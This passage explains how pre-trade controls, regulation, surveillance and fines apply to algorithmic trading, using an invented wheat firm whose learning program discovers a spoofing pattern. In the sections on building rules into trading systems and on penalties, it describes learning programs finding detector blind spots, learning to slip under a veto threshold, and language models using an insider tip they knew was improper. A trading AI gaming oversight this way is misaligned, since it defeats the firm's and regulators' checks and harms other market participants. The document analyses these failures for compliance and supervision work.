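Pre-trade controls are automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the exchange. A firm can use them without knowing whether a program learned its behaviour or a person designed it. Firms use them mainly to catch faults like Knight's runaway orders and Citigroup's mistyped basket, but they also limit what a program can do in search of profit. Of the usual checks, only self-match prevention deals directly with something resembling market abuse.

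### One order and its checks

Suppose the invented wheat firm trades a futures contract for 5,000 bushels at about $6.00 a bushel, so one lot is worth about $30,000. Every order from its program has to pass through the firm's gateway, a server that compares the order with preset limits. If the firm isn't a member of the exchange, the order also goes through a broker, which applies its own limits. The firm's limits might look like this:

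| Check | Limit | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | 50 lots | An extra zero |
| Order value | $1.6 million | A value typed as a quantity |
| Price collar | Within 3% of the last trade | A bid far above the market |
| Position | 60 lots bought or sold, if every waiting order fills | Many small orders adding up |
| Credit | $150,000 of collateral, at $2,000 per lot | Losses the firm can't pay |
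| Duplicates | Three identical orders per second | A loop that resends one order |
| Message rate | 50 messages per second | A program flooding the exchange |
| Repetition | 1,000 rounds, then a person must restart the program | A strategy running out of control |
| Self-match | The firm's own orders can't trade with each other | Accidental self-trades |

The position check counts waiting orders because they could all fill before the firm can react. The broker often sets the credit limit, since it may have to pay if the firm can't. If two of the firm's own orders would trade with each other, self-match prevention usually cancels one of them. According to the CFTC, Oystacher used this feature to withdraw his misleading orders.

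Now suppose an extra zero makes the program bid for 400 lots at $6.00. The size check blocks the order. If someone forgot to set a size limit, the value check would block it, since 400 lots are worth $12 million.

A faulty program might instead send 40 bids for ten lots each, at slightly different prices. Each bid would pass the size and value checks. If the firm held no wheat, the position check would let the first six through and block the seventh. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA therefore expects firms to limit both the original order and the smaller orders that a program splits it into, and to check that the smaller orders don't add up to more than the original. Knight's eighth server kept trading because no check compared the total of the smaller orders with the original order.

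How well a limit stops an order depends on how easily it can be overridden. ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order, from soft blocks, which warn the trader but let the order continue if the trader confirms it. If a trader or trading desk can override a limit, ESMA doesn't count it as a hard block. It also recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as retyping the order's details, whereas Citigroup's trader had dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click.

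If harmful orders get through anyway, staff can use a kill switch, which immediately cancels the firm's waiting orders. It can't reverse trades, and unless software triggers it, somebody first has to notice that something is wrong.

### A harmful sequence that passes

The wheat firm's program now has two lots to sell. The best bid is $6.0000 and the best ask is $6.0025.

| Event | Largest holding if every waiting bid fills |
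|---|---|
| Program offers 2 lots at $6.0025 | 2 lots |
| Program bids for 40 lots at $5.9975 | 42 lots |
| Another trader buys the 2 lots | 40 lots |
| Program cancels its bid | 0 lots |

The firm has sold 10,000 bushels for a quarter of a cent per bushel more than the best bid, which earns it an extra $25. If it does this 200 times a day, it makes an extra $5,000.

Every order passes the pre-trade checks. The large bid is for 40 lots, worth just under $1.2 million, at a price close to the market. The firm could hold at most 42 lots, which would need $84,000 of collateral. Each round takes three messages, so 200 rounds stay well below the message limit. The firm's bid and offer can't trade with each other because they are at different prices.

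The cancellation makes the sequence look like spoofing, but it's also the message a firm has least reason to block with a risk check, because it reduces the amount the firm could lose. Of the checks in the table, only the message limit could stop a cancellation.

A tighter position limit would have helped. The firm never wanted to hold more than ten lots, so it could have set the limit at ten. The program already held two lots, so it could then have bid for only eight. In the small order book from the earlier spoofing example, a bid for 40 lots would raise the imbalance from −0.07 to 0.56, but a bid for eight would raise it only to 0.17. If other programs reacted only above one third, the threshold that Cartea and colleagues use, the smaller bid would not mislead them and the strategy would stop being profitable.

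If other programs reacted to smaller imbalances, though, the search would probably settle on eight lots. A limit restricts which orders an optimizer can try, but profit from a misleading order within the limit still counts in full. A tight limit therefore makes manipulation smaller, and sometimes unprofitable, without distinguishing forbidden profits from permitted ones.

Links between markets are harder still to check. Athena's late purchases were profitable because of its order in the closing auction, and SEBI's case against Jane Street depends on comparing trades in shares and futures with positions in options. If a firm sends its share orders through one broker and its options orders through another, neither broker can compare the two. The firm can, but its position limits would normally measure how much it could lose, so a profitable manipulation might look safe.

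ESMA describes the purpose of the checks as preventing erroneous orders and malfunctions that could disrupt the market, so these gaps don't mean the checks have failed.

### What the law requires

The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the main American rule for shares and other securities. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, including those that let customers use their access. They must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, fall outside reasonable limits on price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself, even if a customer's program generates the orders. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that the checks comply with the rule.

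The rule also covers legal requirements. The text in Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* defines these broadly, to include all federal securities laws and exchange rules that apply to market access. But a broker has to block an order only if it breaks a requirement that applies before the order goes in, such as the rules on short sales. A ban on spoofing is hard to enforce at that point, because a single large bid looks the same whether or not the trader intends to cancel it. The rule also requires brokers to send their surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades, but a successful spoof order would not appear in these reports because it is never filled.

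FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page tells firms to test their controls periodically and refers them to two notices. Regulatory Notice 15-09 recommends practices for developing, testing and supervising trading software. Regulatory Notice 16-21 announced that people who design, develop or significantly modify trading algorithms would have to register, which involves passing an exam. Someone who helps build a trading algorithm should therefore know at least some of the rules missing from its objective.

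The EU's rules cover more of a program's life, starting before it is in use. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually called RTS 6, a firm has to test the program separately from its live systems, and someone chosen by senior management has to authorize its release. The firm must also set limits on the program's orders and positions, the number of products it can trade, and the number of exchanges it can use.

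Once the program is trading, RTS 6 requires price collars, limits on order size and value, message limits, and a cap on how often a strategy can repeat before a person restarts it. The firm must have a kill switch and be able to tell which program sent each order. Traders and an independent risk team must watch for signs of disorderly trading while the program runs.

The firm's risk staff write a report on its yearly self-assessment, and senior managers have to approve the report. The firm also has to test whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months.

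The testing rules are the most relevant to learned violations, because they require the firm to make sure a program "does not behave in an unintended manner". The testing criteria don't specifically mention market-abuse law, which RTS 6 covers in a separate article on surveillance. But the criteria do include compliance with exchange rules, which often ban manipulation, and ESMA reads the testing duty as covering abusive practices.

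A firm could test for the wheat program's pattern even on recorded prices, because the program would probably still place the large bids once training has ended. Testers could count how often it placed a large order, traded a small amount on the other side, and then cancelled the large order. The test wouldn't show whether spoofing was profitable.

Britain kept RTS 6 after Brexit. The current text, in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), has a slightly different article on the yearly assessment because the FCA (2025) amended the standard with effect from 23 October 2025. The change mainly replaced references to EU law, and the Bank of England's *PS16/25* (2025) described its own matching amendment as minor.

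In July 2026 the FCA also proposed moving parts of its separate standard for exchanges' systems into its main rulebook, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026). The final policy should appear in the first half of 2027. For now, RTS 6 governs firms' own controls.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many applied them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. The firms introduced new programs slowly, often starting with small trades that staff monitored closely.

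The weaknesses were mostly in how firms managed and tested the programs. Some firms had not documented who was responsible for each control. Some compliance staff understood the controls poorly or lacked the technical knowledge to challenge how a program traded. Some firms tested programs in too narrow a range of market conditions, and firms that bought algorithms relied on the seller's tests.

The most important finding for unstated rules is that some firms concentrated on whether a program worked properly and left closer consideration of misconduct to surveillance after trading. The FCA said firms should consider misconduct throughout development and testing. If a firm waits until surveillance, a learning program may profit from manipulation in live trading for weeks before anyone checks what it has learned.

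The FCA praised firms that kept a detailed list of their algorithms, with a description of what each was meant to do. Such a description would be particularly useful for a learning program, because reviewers can't work out its intended behaviour from the code. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator gave all ten firms individual feedback and required two of them to attest, or formally confirm, that they would deal with their problems.

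In 2024, authorities across the EU reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in response to a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022. Most firms had such controls, but their practices varied widely and were "not always robust". ESMA issued its briefing after the review but didn't say how many firms fell short. National authorities may use the guidance when they inspect firms.

ESMA's guidance also covers AI. When firms set their limits, ESMA expects them to consider the full range of signals a model might send to the trading system, because the system may act on them without human intervention. It says firms should consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. It also says algorithms should be explainable, because compliance staff must understand in general how they work. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk,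 so its stricter duties for high-risk systems don't apply.

ESMA considers it good practice for firms to measure how much their own orders move the market during the day and adjust their limits accordingly. This comes closer to addressing manipulation than its other suggestions. Such a check might have flagged Athena's last-second purchases, which moved prices visibly. It would be less likely to catch the wheat program, which gains a quarter of a cent at a time and whose large bids never trade.

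### What the staff say about the controls

People who work with these controls have noticed similar problems. *The practical consequences of the transformation of the UK fixed income, currency, and commodity markets* (Culley, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, draws on 35 interviews from 2021. Most interviewees worked for British investment firms, and the others came from software vendors, consultancies and regulators. A related article, *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* (Culley, 2023), used 19 interviews about RTS 6.

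The interviewees had little to say about the limits on orders. Culley suggests that firms may already have been used to such checks, or may have set the limits so high that traders rarely noticed them. Firms might also have set the limits once and forgotten them. The interviews can't show which explanation is right, but high limits would matter for the wheat firm, whose 50-lot limit let it bid for four times as much wheat as it ever wanted to hold.

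One experienced metals trader thought the checks focused too much on message rates and price movements, which don't necessarily reveal "the underlying aim of the strategy". The wheat program exploits this weakness. Somebody has to know what a strategy is for, but a senior manager at another firm doubted that many people outside the trading and development teams understood even in basic terms what each algorithm did.

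Compliance staff often have to rely on what programmers tell them. One interviewee who had held senior compliance jobs at several firms doubted that this amounted to an independent check. Another manager said that training on market abuse had traditionally been for traders, though developers could now have a much greater effect on the market. Culley recommends mandatory qualifications for key staff who work with algorithms.

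Kill switches varied more than the law's wording suggests. At some firms, the switch was part of the automated system, while at others it was a chain of people who could intervene. One manager said the firm had no kill switch as such, because it didn't trade its own money. Culley also found that some real-time monitoring software was basic, and that surveillance professionals preferred to analyse trades the next day, when they could see what had happened after the trades.

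One manager admitted that the firm had deliberately slowed some algorithms so that stricter requirements wouldn't apply to them. The firm's staff were optimizing around a threshold, much as a program would, though this may have been legal, and regulators may even have wanted slower trading.

The interviews are five years old, and interviewees may have been reluctant to discuss serious failures. One senior manager could not recall any significant misconduct resulting from poor approval of an algorithm. Still, the FCA's later review of different evidence found the same gaps in compliance staff's technical knowledge, which makes that part of Culley's account more convincing.

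### Three ways to build a rule into a trading system

Ordinary limits don't identify manipulation, so a firm could try to build the rule against it into the trading system. The firm could remove some actions from the list the program can choose from, subtract a penalty from the program's reward during training, or have a second program veto suspicious actions.

Removing actions gives the strongest guarantee, because a program can't learn to use an action it doesn't have. This does little to hinder an execution program like RBC's Aiden, which doesn't need to sell when its job is to buy. It hinders a market maker much more, because a market maker has to buy, sell and cancel. If the wheat firm required every order to stay in the market for at least one second, for example, the program would have to leave its honest offers there while prices moved against it.

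Self-match prevention blocks self-trades and interferes less with honest trading, which rarely depends on them. Most other rules are harder to express as a list of permitted actions. The program may also find a way to break another rule using the actions that remain, as a program like Aiden could by pushing up its own benchmark.

A penalty leaves all the actions available but makes suspicious ones less attractive. If a detector flags a share p of misleading rounds during training, the average score for such a round is

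score = profit − p × penalty

Suppose a misleading round earns $25, the detector flags 30% of these rounds, and each flagged round is penalized $100. The average score is −$5, so the program learns to avoid misleading rounds. But if it finds a variation that the detector flags only 20% of the time, the average score is +$5, and training favours that variation.

The firm could double the penalty to $200, which would lower the variation's score to −$15. But the detector will also flag some honest trading by mistake. If it flags 1% of honest rounds, those rounds would earn $1.50 each but incur an average penalty of $2, so the program would learn to stop making markets honestly too. Byrd's detector-guided programs may have found variations that their detector missed.

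A penalty also works only while the program is learning. After training, the penalty can't stop the program from repeating a violation that the detector missed, or from behaving differently in market conditions that the training didn't include.

A veto works during live trading, but it is hard to time. If a second program blocks the cancellation of the wheat firm's 40-lot bid, it acts too late, because other traders have already seen the bid, and it leaves the firm with an order it doesn't want. To block the bid itself, the second program would have to predict the cancellation.

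It could base that prediction on the program's record. For example, it could count the rounds in which the program sells a few lots and immediately withdraws a large bid, and after 20 such rounds in a day, refuse any further bid above ten lots. If the program attempted 200 rounds a day, this would block 90% of the misleading bids, all but the first 20. It would also delay every order and block some honest trades. Even a few microseconds of delay could matter to a firm that competes on speed.

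A veto can also fail for lack of information. The language model that reviewed requests on Li and colleagues' simulated exchange had no information about the other agents' activity, so it could approve ordinary requests that together amounted to manipulation. A trading firm's veto program would have the same problem if it monitored only one account or one market.

If the trading program keeps learning while the veto is active, it may learn to get around the veto, because blocked orders earn nothing. For example, it may learn to stop after 19 rounds. Training the program without the veto avoids this, unless staff then choose between versions by their live profits with the veto switched on. That choice would also favour the versions that were best at getting past the veto.

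An execution program can usually do without many actions, so removing them is the best first step. A market maker needs those actions, so a tight position limit and a veto that takes earlier rounds into account would work better. A penalty is a useful addition to these measures but a poor substitute for them, because a large enough profit can outweigh it. Penalties and vetoes also require someone to describe the forbidden pattern in advance, and the most obvious source of such descriptions is trading that someone has already caught.

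## What do surveillance and penalties change?

Surveillance means examining orders and trades for signs of abuse, usually afterward. It can use facts that aren't available when checking a single order, such as whether the order traded, how soon its owner cancelled it, and how often the same firm has done this before. If surveillance leads to a penalty, the firm has a reason to stop. But the program will keep trading the same way until someone at the firm changes its training, limits or code.

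### From raw messages to a case

Several organizations look for the same abuse. Trading firms and brokers run their own alerts, and exchanges monitor the messages they receive. In the EU and Britain, these firms, brokers and exchanges must report suspicious orders and transactions to the regulator without delay, even if the orders were never executed. American brokers file suspicious activity reports with the Treasury.

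Suppose the invented wheat firm's program completes one of its 200 daily rounds. The exchange records four events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:15:02.100 | Firm offers 2 lots at $6.0025 |
| 10:15:02.101 | Firm bids for 40 lots at $5.9975 |
| 10:15:02.640 | Another trader buys the 2 lots |
| 10:15:02.644 | Firm cancels its bid for 40 lots |

Surveillance software first links the messages, matching the cancellation to its bid, and rebuilds the order book as other traders saw it. A simple alert rule might then flag a large order that the firm cancels within a second of trading a much smaller one on the other side. This round fits the rule because the bid was 20 times the size of the offer and the firm canceled it four milliseconds after the sale.

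One match is weak evidence, since honest market makers also cancel orders after a trade. The software might therefore wait for 20 matches in a day before alerting an analyst. The analyst compares how often the firm's small and large orders fill, a comparison that provided strong evidence against Coscia. The analyst also checks whether news or a sudden price movement explains the cancellations.

If nothing does, the exchange asks the firm for an explanation. The firm produces its specification, which describes the distant orders as holding a place in the queue. The exchange can test that claim by checking whether the firm sometimes leaves the orders there, as it would if it valued its place. If the answer is unconvincing, the exchange can discipline the firm or refer the case to the CFTC. The agency can demand the search log and the analyst's "Leave it alone" message, which the exchange could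 not have found in its own data.

The firm's own compliance staff could have run the same alert rule, and they would have had access to the search log from the first day. In Europe, though, they would then have had to report their employer.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The wheat case is fairly easy to reconstruct because every message went to one exchange. American shares trade on many exchanges, and each exchange's records show only part of a firm's activity. FINRA used to deal with this by combining brokers' order records with data from exchanges that had hired it to help regulate them, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Since 2016, FINRA has sent brokers regular reports of suspected spoofing across markets.

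The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, does this on a much larger scale. It is a database of orders for American shares and options that lets regulators follow each order from its arrival to its trade or cancellation. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, traces the CAT's origin to the Flash Crash of 2010. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build it, and in July 2024 they reported that it was complete. It is now the only source that gives regulators individual orders from across the markets.

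The CAT doesn't cover futures, so neither Coscia's trades nor the wheat firm's would appear in it. Regulators could use it to compare trading in American shares with a position in options, the kind of comparison SEBI made in the Jane Street case, but not with a position in index futures.

After complaints about privacy, the SEC let the exchanges remove customers' names, addresses and years of birth from the Consolidated Audit Trail, and made the change permanent in January 2026. Regulators who find a suspicious pattern have to get the trader's identity elsewhere, for example through an older system for requesting records from brokers.

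Cost is the other main complaint. In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, more than four times as much. The original plan was for 58 billion records a day, but the actual number has been significantly higher.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the CAT and funding it through Congress, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). Exchanges and brokers would still report substantially the same data. Citadel, Nasdaq and FINRA had supported funding from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public can comment on the proposal until 25 January 2027. In June, Better Markets had urged the SEC not to dismantle the system any further. The November plan would keep most of the system, but surveillance would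 depend on whether Congress funds it.

Clock differences limit what investigators can prove about fast trading from CAT data. Under the proposal, most firms' clocks would have to be within 50 milliseconds of official time, so two brokers' clocks could differ by up to 100 milliseconds. If one broker recorded the wheat firm's sale and another recorded its cancellation four milliseconds later, the cancellation could appear to have come first. To establish the actual order, they would need the exchanges' more precise timestamps.

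### How detectors read a sequence

A person chose the thresholds for the alert rule in the wheat example. Other detectors learn from labelled examples, as Byrd's neural network did, or learn what ordinary trading looks like and flag whatever departs from it. Labelled examples are scarce because they must come from proven cases or from someone's judgement about what spoofing looks like.

*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) calculates whether a spoofer would profit from each order, so it doesn't need labels. It uses records of individual bitcoin and ether orders on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange.

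Their method begins by summarizing recent orders. Each past limit order contributes

weight = v × e^(−βt) × e^(−ηd)

where v is the order's size in dollars, t the seconds since it arrived, and d its distance from the middle of the market in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. The constants β and η determine how quickly the weight falls with time and distance. A $25,000 bid placed a tenth of a second ago, seven basis points away, has a weight of about 4,570 if β is 10 and η is 0.1. If η is 1, the weight is only about 8.

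Fabre and Challet add up these weights separately for buy and sell orders, using three values of β and four of η. The current spread and six similar measures of market orders bring the total to 31 inputs. A neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units uses them to forecast how the price will move over the next second. The forecast is a probability distribution, so it also gives the chance that the price will reach any particular order.

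The last step imagines a trader who wants to sell $100 of bitcoin at the best ask. For each new bid, the method compares this trader's expected costs with and without that bid in the market:

expected gain = cost without the bid − cost with the bid

The bid may help the trader sell at a good price. But if the bid is filled, the trader has to resell the unwanted bitcoin and pay a fee. The method flags an order as suspicious if it is worth at least $4,500 and the expected gain is positive. It treats large sell orders the same way, with the sides reversed.

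Fabre and Challet applied this rule to 88 million bitcoin orders from four days in December 2024. The rule flagged 31% of the 8.6 million large orders.

| Large orders | Average size | Average distance from best price | Average price move in the next second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | $25,291 | 7.45 basis points | 0.15 basis points |
| Normal | $15,980 | 4.06 basis points | 0.05 basis points |

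The price move is positive if it went in the direction the order would encourage. Many suspicious orders also arrived in bursts with similar, round sizes, which suggests they came from the same trader.

A flag means that a spoofer could have profited from the order, so the 31% is not an estimate of how much spoofing took place. The rule scores an order when it arrives, before anyone can know whether its owner will cancel it, and the data didn't identify traders. Market makers also place large orders at several prices for honest reasons.

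Fabre and Challet take the differences in the table as support for their method, and argue that spoofers rarely use the best price. Their reasoning is partly circular. Selling $100 of bitcoin with a waiting order saves the imagined trader about 5 cents in fees, so a $25,000 bid that raises the chance of that sale by ten percentage points is worth about half a cent. If the bid trades, reselling the bitcoin costs at least $12.50 in fees. The bid is worthwhile only if it trades less than about once in 2,500 attempts, so the rule will mostly flag orders far from the best price, whether or not spoofers prefer them.

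The price moves are better evidence, but they are mainly evidence that the network can predict prices. A stronger test would use an exchange's account records to check whether the accounts that placed the flagged orders then traded on the other side and cancelled those orders.

The method takes less than 100 microseconds per order, which is fast enough to be useful. It would work best as a first filter, with a second stage that checks what each trader did next.

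### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if abuse is rare. Suppose one in 10,000 order sequences is abusive, and a detector flags 99% of abusive sequences and 1% of honest ones. Out of a million sequences, 100 are abusive, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest sequences, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alerts are correct.

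| Honest sequences flagged | False alerts per million sequences | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49.8% |

The detector already catches nearly all abuse, so improving its ability to catch more would hardly help. Reducing false alarms would make much more difference. If regulators divided the CAT's 58 billion daily records into sequences of 20, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 29 million false alerts a day.

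The same arithmetic applies to the 8.6 million large orders in the Coinbase study. If one in 10,000 was a spoof, there were about 860 spoofs, and at most one in 3,100 flagged orders was a spoof. Spoofing may be far more common than that on cryptocurrency exchanges, but the study can't show how common.

Counting flags per trader helps distinguish spoofers from honest traders. If a detector flags 1% of an honest trader's rounds at random, 200 rounds a day produce about two flags. A program that spoofs in every round would get about 198. A threshold of 20 flags a day would separate the two almost perfectly.

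But false alarms are often not random. A trader who regularly places larger orders than necessary, to be sure of covering a risk, may trigger the same alert every time. More data will make that trader look more suspicious, so someone has to ask why the orders are so large. Traders may also adapt to a detector, so its accuracy on past cases can overstate its accuracy on new ones.

### How a fine enters the calculation

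A firm that cares only about expected profit will break a rule if

G > p × (G + F)

where G is the extra profit from breaking it, p is the chance that the authorities catch and penalize the firm, and F is the fine. The firm also has to give back G if it is caught.

The wheat firm makes an extra $5,000 a day, or $1.25 million over 250 trading days. To make the scheme unprofitable on average, a fine has to exceed $1.25 million if p is 50%, and $23.75 million, or 19 times the profit, if p is 5%. Coscia's civil settlement took back his $1.4 million and added a penalty of the same size. The settlement alone would deter a purely calculating trader only if the chance of being caught was above 50%. His prison sentence made the real penalty much heavier.

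Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, put the fine directly into a trading program's objective. Their trader has 30 shares to sell within 300 seconds, in a simulated market based on Nasdaq data for Intel. At every moment the program can offer shares for sale, sell immediately, or also place large misleading bids. It maximizes

revenue − inventory penalty − f × seconds spent spoofing

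where f is the expected fine per second. The table gives averages over 10,000 simulations. Revenue is before the fine.

| f | Shares sold with waiting orders | Shares sold immediately | Shares bought through misleading bids | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 24.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 | $3,011.82 |
| $0.027 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 4.5 | $3,006.76 |
| $0.04 | 5.9 | 24.1 | 0 | $2,999.69 |

With no fine, the program spoofs for most of the period and makes $12.13 more than an honest one. As the fine rises, it spoofs less, and at $0.04 per second it behaves exactly like the honest program. In this example, the fine needed to stop the spoofing is between $0.027 and $0.04 per second.

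If the program in the middle row spoofs for 200 seconds, it gains $7.07 in revenue and its expected fines are $5.40. Spoofing is therefore still worthwhile unless the inventory penalty outweighs the $1.67 difference. At $0.04 per second, the expected fines would be $8.00, more than the revenue, so the program would do better to stop.

These are expected fines. If the authorities catch only 5% of such trading, the actual fine has to be 20 times as large, or $0.54 to $0.80 per second. For 200 seconds, that is a fine of $108 to $160 to prevent a gain of about $7.

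The exact threshold is only a rough estimate. The model assumes that other traders fully believe the misleading bids, and without a fine these bids raise the share price by 52 cents in five minutes. The bids are also at the best price, where Fabre and Challet think spoofers rarely place them. But the general result doesn't depend on these details. An optimizer with the expected fine in its objective treats it like any other trading cost, and spoofs whenever the gain is larger.

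### A program that has never paid a fine

That model includes the fine in its formula from the start, but a learning program can account for a cost only after encountering it in training. Recorded prices and most simulated markets include no regulator. For a program trained on either, f is zero, so it has the incentives in the first row of the table, however large real fines are.

Learning in a live market wouldn't solve this, because fines arrive too late. Suppose a program makes one decision per second, and its training discounts rewards by 0.01% for each second of delay. A fine that arrives after one trading day of six and a half hours would count for about 10% of its value, and one that arrives after five trading days would count for less than 0.001%. The SEC charged Mingran Wang more than four years after his alleged spoofing began. By then, a firm would probably have replaced the program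 several times.

Penalties fall on the firm, so its staff have to make them affect the trading program. Staff can limit the actions available to the program, block some of the actions it chooses, or reduce its reward when it commits a violation.

If they choose the charge and want the program to obey the rule, the charge has to be more than the violation could ever earn, even if the firm thinks regulators would never notice. If the charge were only the fine the firm expects, p × (G + F), the program would learn to break the law wherever enforcement is weak, because the expected fine there is smaller than the profit.

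Penalties can also change which programs stay in use. If firms switch off only the programs that regulators catch, the remaining ones will increasingly be those that comply with the rules and those whose violations surveillance misses, even if nobody intends this. A firm that learns from a case should therefore check whether its other programs have the same effect as the one that was caught, including programs that have never triggered an alert.

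Language models are a partial exception, because their training data includes information about fines and a firm can mention fines in the prompt. But the models in the insider-trading experiments often used the tip even after identifying it as improper, so information about penalties may not be enough to prevent violations.

### Britain's higher minimum penalty

In Britain, the penalty for individuals has recently gone up. *Decision Procedure and Penalties Manual updates* (2026), a consultation the FCA published in June, explains how the regulator calculates penalties. The FCA first takes away any financial benefit from the misconduct and adds a disciplinary amount based on seriousness. It then considers whether the total is proportionate and large enough to deter, and whether mitigating factors or an early settlement justify a change.

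Since 2010, the minimum starting disciplinary amount for serious market abuse by an individual had been £100,000. The FCA proposed raising it to £150,000 to account for inflation, then adjusting it every two years. Professional Adviser's *FCA raises minimum market abuse penalty to £150,000* (2026) reported on 30 November that the FCA had made the increase.

By the FCA's preferred measure, prices rose 57.5% between March 2010 and March 2026, so the new minimum is worth slightly less than the old one was when the regulator introduced it. Even so, the new minimum would deter someone who expects to make £50,000 from abuse if the chance of being caught is above 25%, while the old one would have deterred them only if it was above 33%.

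The FCA can set a penalty below the minimum because of mitigating factors, settlement or serious financial hardship, and it can increase a penalty that wouldn't deter a wealthy person. Tribunals limit the sanctions it can impose. According to *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals* (Umesh, 2026), rulings had forced the regulator to reduce sanctions on several individuals, including the former Barclays chief executive Jes Staley, whose case wasn't about market abuse.

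The higher minimum fine will probably have little direct effect on learned violations. It applies to people whose abuse the FCA considers serious, and the FCA usually puts deliberate abuse in that category. If a program learned to spoof and nobody at the firm knew, there may be no such person to fine. At the wheat firm, the analyst who noticed the pattern and wrote "Leave it alone" would have much more reason to worry than the programmers who started the search.
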